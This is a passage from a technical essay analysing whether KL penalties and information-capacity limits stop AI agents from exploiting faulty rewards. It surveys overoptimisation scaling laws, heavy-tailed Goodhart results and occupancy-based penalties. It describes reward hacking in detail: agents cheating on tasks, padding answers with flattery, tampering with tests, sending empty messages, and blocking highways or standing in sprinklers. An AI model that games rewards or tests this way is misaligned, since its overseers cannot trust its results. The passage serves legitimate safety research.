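The number of bits also depends on what counts as an action. Writing a program takes thousands of actions if each keystroke counts as one, but choosing between two finished programs can be a single action. That action carries at most 1 bit of information about the state, however capable the programs are. A low limit therefore does not ensure that an agent plans less or that its plans are simple.

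Nor does policy information measure what the agent's behaviour reveals about how its world works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much an observer learns about an environment from being told which policy is optimal in it. The environment has |S| states and |A| actions, and the observer starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, treating all possible sets of them as equally likely. The reward depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. The answer is exactly

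|S| log₂|A| bits

Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments by a factor of |A|^|S|. This is because almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy, and each of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Harwood and colleagues prove that the shares are equal by taking an environment where one policy is best and swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where a second policy would act differently. The second policy is then best in the altered environment. The result holds for discounted, finite-horizon (under mild conditions) and long-run average reward.

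For 64 states and four actions, this comes to 128 bits, while each action carries at most 2 bits about the state. The result applies to every optimal policy, including one that always moves left. That policy has zero policy information, but an observer who learns that it is optimal still gains 128 bits about the environment, because this rules out every environment in which another move would have been better in some state.

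The 128-bit figure assumes that the observer knows the policy is optimal and knows nothing else about the environment. In an ordinary grid world, where each move leads to a neighbouring cell, an observer would already know most of the transitions and would learn less. The figure also assumes that the agent is free to choose any policy. If a limit of 0 bits forced an agent to pick one of the four constant policies, its choice could carry at most 2 bits of information about the environment.

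A capacity limit can therefore reduce what a policy reveals about its environment, but even a low limit per decision allows the policy to reveal a good deal. Suppose an agent visits the 64 states equally often and takes the same action in all but one. Its policy information is 0.12 bits. There are 768 such policies, counting every combination of usual action, exceptional state and exceptional action, so the agent's choice among them can carry up to 9.6 bits about the environment. A stochastic policy can carry more, even if its actions don't depend on the state, because its exact action frequencies can encode facts about the environment. An observer would need to watch many decisions to recover those facts.

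## KL penalties when the reward is wrong

Agents still exploit faulty rewards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of December 2026, the rates in its four newest model reports range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

In language-model training, a KL penalty is a common defence against errors in the reward. Nearly all the evidence on whether it works concerns a fixed reference policy, which already gives different answers to different prompts. A capacity limit instead uses a learned default policy that is the same for every prompt, so only part of the evidence applies to it.

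### The objective in training from human feedback

Training from human feedback starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole answer y, and the reward model's score r̂(x,y) is the proxy reward. The objective is

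maximise over π: E[r̂(x,y)] − λ E[D(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))]

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

This is the solution for a single decision, with π_ref in place of the default ρ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior that the reward updates.

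With a learned default that ignores the prompt, the penalty would instead be λ times the mutual information between prompt and answer. The two penalties can differ greatly for the same exploit. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that end with a certain flattering paragraph, and the language model learns to add it every time. If the reference policy would write that paragraph with probability e⁻⁵⁰, adding it raises the KL penalty by about 50 nats per answer, before multiplying by λ. The mutual information does not change, because deleting the paragraph recovers the original answer.

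### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasing optimisation pressure. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90% of these labels and kept the rest as a test set. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on each proxy's score and tracked its gold score. In most runs they set λ to zero, so the KL divergence from the initial policy was only a measure of how far training had moved the model.

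The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their errors took over more slowly. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score is back at its starting level at d = exp(α/β). By this formula, a model loses its whole gain once its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak.

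Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same proxy score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

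Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning and varied its weight. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

If this holds, a penalty helps only by stopping the model near the peak, and a designer without a gold score cannot tell where that is. The designer may set λ so high that the model misses useful improvement, or so low that it goes past the peak.

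The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that large, unstable KL divergence usually came with severe exploitation of the reward. A stronger penalty for moving away from the initial model slowed training but typically produced better-looking images.

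True reward could also rise and then fall under a capacity limit, since this pattern comes from errors in the proxy. The early stopping carries over less easily. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If a model lengthens all its answers in the same way, its KL divergence from a fixed reference policy grows, and the penalty eventually stops it. With a capacity limit, the learned default would shift towards longer answers along with the policy, so the penalty might barely change.

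### Rare answers with enormous rewards

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the exploitation came with a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that exploitation can occur without a large divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly high rewards become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this chance is 1/t² under the reference policy, and a new policy raises it to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. Answers with rewards above t then contribute at least 10 to the average proxy reward, however large t is. The table compares the KL divergence this change requires with that required for a light tail, where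 the original chance is e⁻ᵗ.

| t | New chance of a reward above t | KL with a heavy tail, nats | KL with a light tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the required KL falls towards zero, so no penalty weight can prevent the exploit. The required KL stays near 10 nats with the light tail.

In the last row, the model answers as before 99.9% of the time. So if the enormous rewards are errors, its proxy reward is much higher than the reference policy's, but its true reward is about the same. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist for language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. They do not show that training would find these policies, and they think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large.

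Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where the true reward V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference policy. The optimal policy reweights the reference probabilities by exp(V/λ)·exp(X/λ), which raises the averages of V and X by 1/λ each, so half the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The KL divergence is 1/λ², so average true reward grows as √KL. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version: if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, a small enough λ makes average true reward as high as you like.

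In that case a weaker penalty is always better, which does not match the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They derive a similar result for independent noise and conclude that the fall must have another cause. They think the most likely cause is that the proxy is inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Kwa and colleagues also say that real reward errors are probably not independent of true reward.

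The group tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether their scores had light or heavy tails. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one set, from random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Both reward models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

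The extreme case cannot occur when the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the proxy gain to at most about 0.07 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

The heavy-tailed construction works against any fixed default, including one that ignores the state, because it depends only on the distribution of rewards under that default. A learned default gives even less protection, because the agent can exploit the reward without a heavy tail. Suppose an agent with policy information I₀ switches to a single new exploit in a random fraction p of its decisions. Its policy information falls to (1 − p)I₀, so p = 0.1 reduces it by 10%, however unlikely the exploit was beforehand.

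### When the reference policy is an imitation

A language model's reference policy is an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take some dangerous action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1%. This is still a good imitation, since the KL divergence of people's behaviour from it is only 0.01 nats. But an agent that copies the imitation exactly has an infinite KL divergence from people, even though its divergence from the imitation is zero.

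Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. One explanation is that people act normally until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No data can rule this out before the event. If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator has to give this explanation about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the weight of the normal one. An agent that behaves this way after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this is extremely slow.

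No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student, in conversations of 256 tokens (word fragments). A classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to stop a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

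The agents learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Because these exchanges were short, more replies fitted into each conversation. The agents used most of their KL budget in the first few turns, because after several empty messages Mixtral also predicted more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and to that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

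Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget lowered the average KL per token, but empty messages were as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. The average KL per token can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

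A learned default would have reduced the penalty for silence even further, because a policy that acts the same way in every state has no mutual information between states and actions. Because the learned default is averaged over states, it also gives an action some probability in states where that action is wrong. Suppose deleting a file is right in 5% of states and a disaster in the others. An agent that behaves well has a default of 5% for deletion, so the penalty for a wrong deletion is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats. A reference policy that matched careful people in each state would make that penalty infinite, because it would give deletion zero probability in the states where it is a disaster.

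Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several plausible models of the people being imitated. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the models is correct, any policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the people's own policy. The proposal is still only theoretical, because nobody has a practical way to compute the reference.

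### Penalising changes in the states visited

A penalty on action probabilities can be small even when changes in behaviour add up over many steps. Suppose a reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and an agent steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps the agent is on average 100 steps to the right of the start, while the reference policy typically ends within about 32 steps of it.

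Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero under a trusted base policy. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. If each reward is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem is

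true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the agent's distribution of visited states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the agent's visits, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may fall.

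χ² punishes rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. If an agent makes a certain visit 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each such visit adds 6.9 nats to the KL average and 999 to χ². In the heavy-tailed table above, the KL shrinks towards zero, but χ² stays at about 100 in every row. A heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, would still get past it.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments with known true rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

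| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as above | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

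Having a penalty at all made the biggest difference. Even the ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in all five environments, which is good evidence that a fixed reference policy can restrain exploitation. But in the pandemic and glucose tasks, it did little more than return the agent to the base policy. The glucose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalties on visited states did much better there.

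These scores are for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not identify in practice. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the ordinary KL penalty. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

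A capacity limit would probably favour the exploits in the tomato grid and the traffic task. In the tomato grid, a robot is meant to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the traffic task, self-driving cars block the entrances to a highway to raise the average speed. Both exploits mostly involve waiting in one place, which needs little information about the state. A capacity limit also does nothing to keep the agent in familiar states.

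### KL terms in current reasoning models

Developers now train many reasoning models on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Some still include a KL penalty in this training and others don't. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's main models, describes keeping the penalty but adjusting its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers advocate dropping the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

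Among smaller projects, *Euston* (2026) trains a model with a KL penalty weight of 0.001. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same weight where a program can check the answers, but its main runs on other tasks have no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the reference model would not fit in memory. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value and uses 1 as a stress test.

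The smaller weights barely restrain the policy. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e^(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1, about 72 billion at 0.04, and a number with over 400 digits at 0.001. Real algorithms rescale their rewards and stop before reaching the optimum, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Some KL terms keep training stable without tying the model to a trusted starting point. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing such a term made a standard algorithm collapse when rewards were rare. The term penalised departure from the policy that had produced the latest batch of data.

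Even a tiny penalty can determine how a policy chooses among answers that pass equally often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that as λ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with all the failing answers removed. Suppose the reference policy solves a programming task correctly 9% of the time, tampers with the tests 1% of the time and otherwise fails. In the limit, the optimal policy solves the task 90% of the time and cheats 10%, because the penalty preserves the original ratio of honest work to cheating.

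A learned default that ignores the task would not keep that ratio. If the same tampering works on every task but each task needs a different honest solution, the penalty favours tampering, as it favoured covering the camera in the cleaning example.

### Measuring information between prompts and outputs

Some researchers measure mutual information during language-model training, but they usually want more of it. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents' reasoning before they act responds to their situation or follows a template. The agents were mostly built on a model with 3 billion parameters.

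Mutual information is impractical to compute exactly for long texts, so it was estimated with a matching test. The model writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each of 8 prompts, then calculates how probable each piece would be under every prompt. The true prompt should usually give the highest probability if the reasoning depends on it, but only one time in eight if the reasoning follows a template.

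During training, this accuracy fell well before the agents' success rate did. The reasoning still looked varied because its entropy stayed high. Across training runs, the best mutual-information measure correlated with success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

Wang and colleagues partly blame KL and entropy terms, which they say act on every prompt regardless of its content. That description fits an entropy bonus, but a KL penalty towards a reference policy whose outputs depend on the prompt should preserve some of that dependence. In their tests, varying the KL weight barely changed the mutual information. Training only on prompts where some attempts received much higher rewards than others worked better. With one standard algorithm, it raised the best success rate on a box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%.

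For these tasks, limiting the information between prompt and reasoning would be counterproductive. But a capacity limit applies to the final action, and an agent whose reasoning follows a template can still choose actions that depend on its situation. The study also measured task success, so it provides little evidence about reward exploitation.

*UpSkill* (2026) added mutual information to the reward to make a model's answers more varied, but some models increased it by producing distinct kinds of gibberish. A KL penalty significantly reduced this behaviour in one of the models.

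None of these studies limits policy information and then measures how much an agent exploits a faulty reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' environments would suit this test, since each has a proxy reward, a true reward and a base policy. Researchers could train some agents with a learned default policy and others with a fixed reference policy, then compare their true reward at equal proxy reward. They would also need to record how often each agent takes each action, to see whether exploits that work in every state become more common as the limit tightens.
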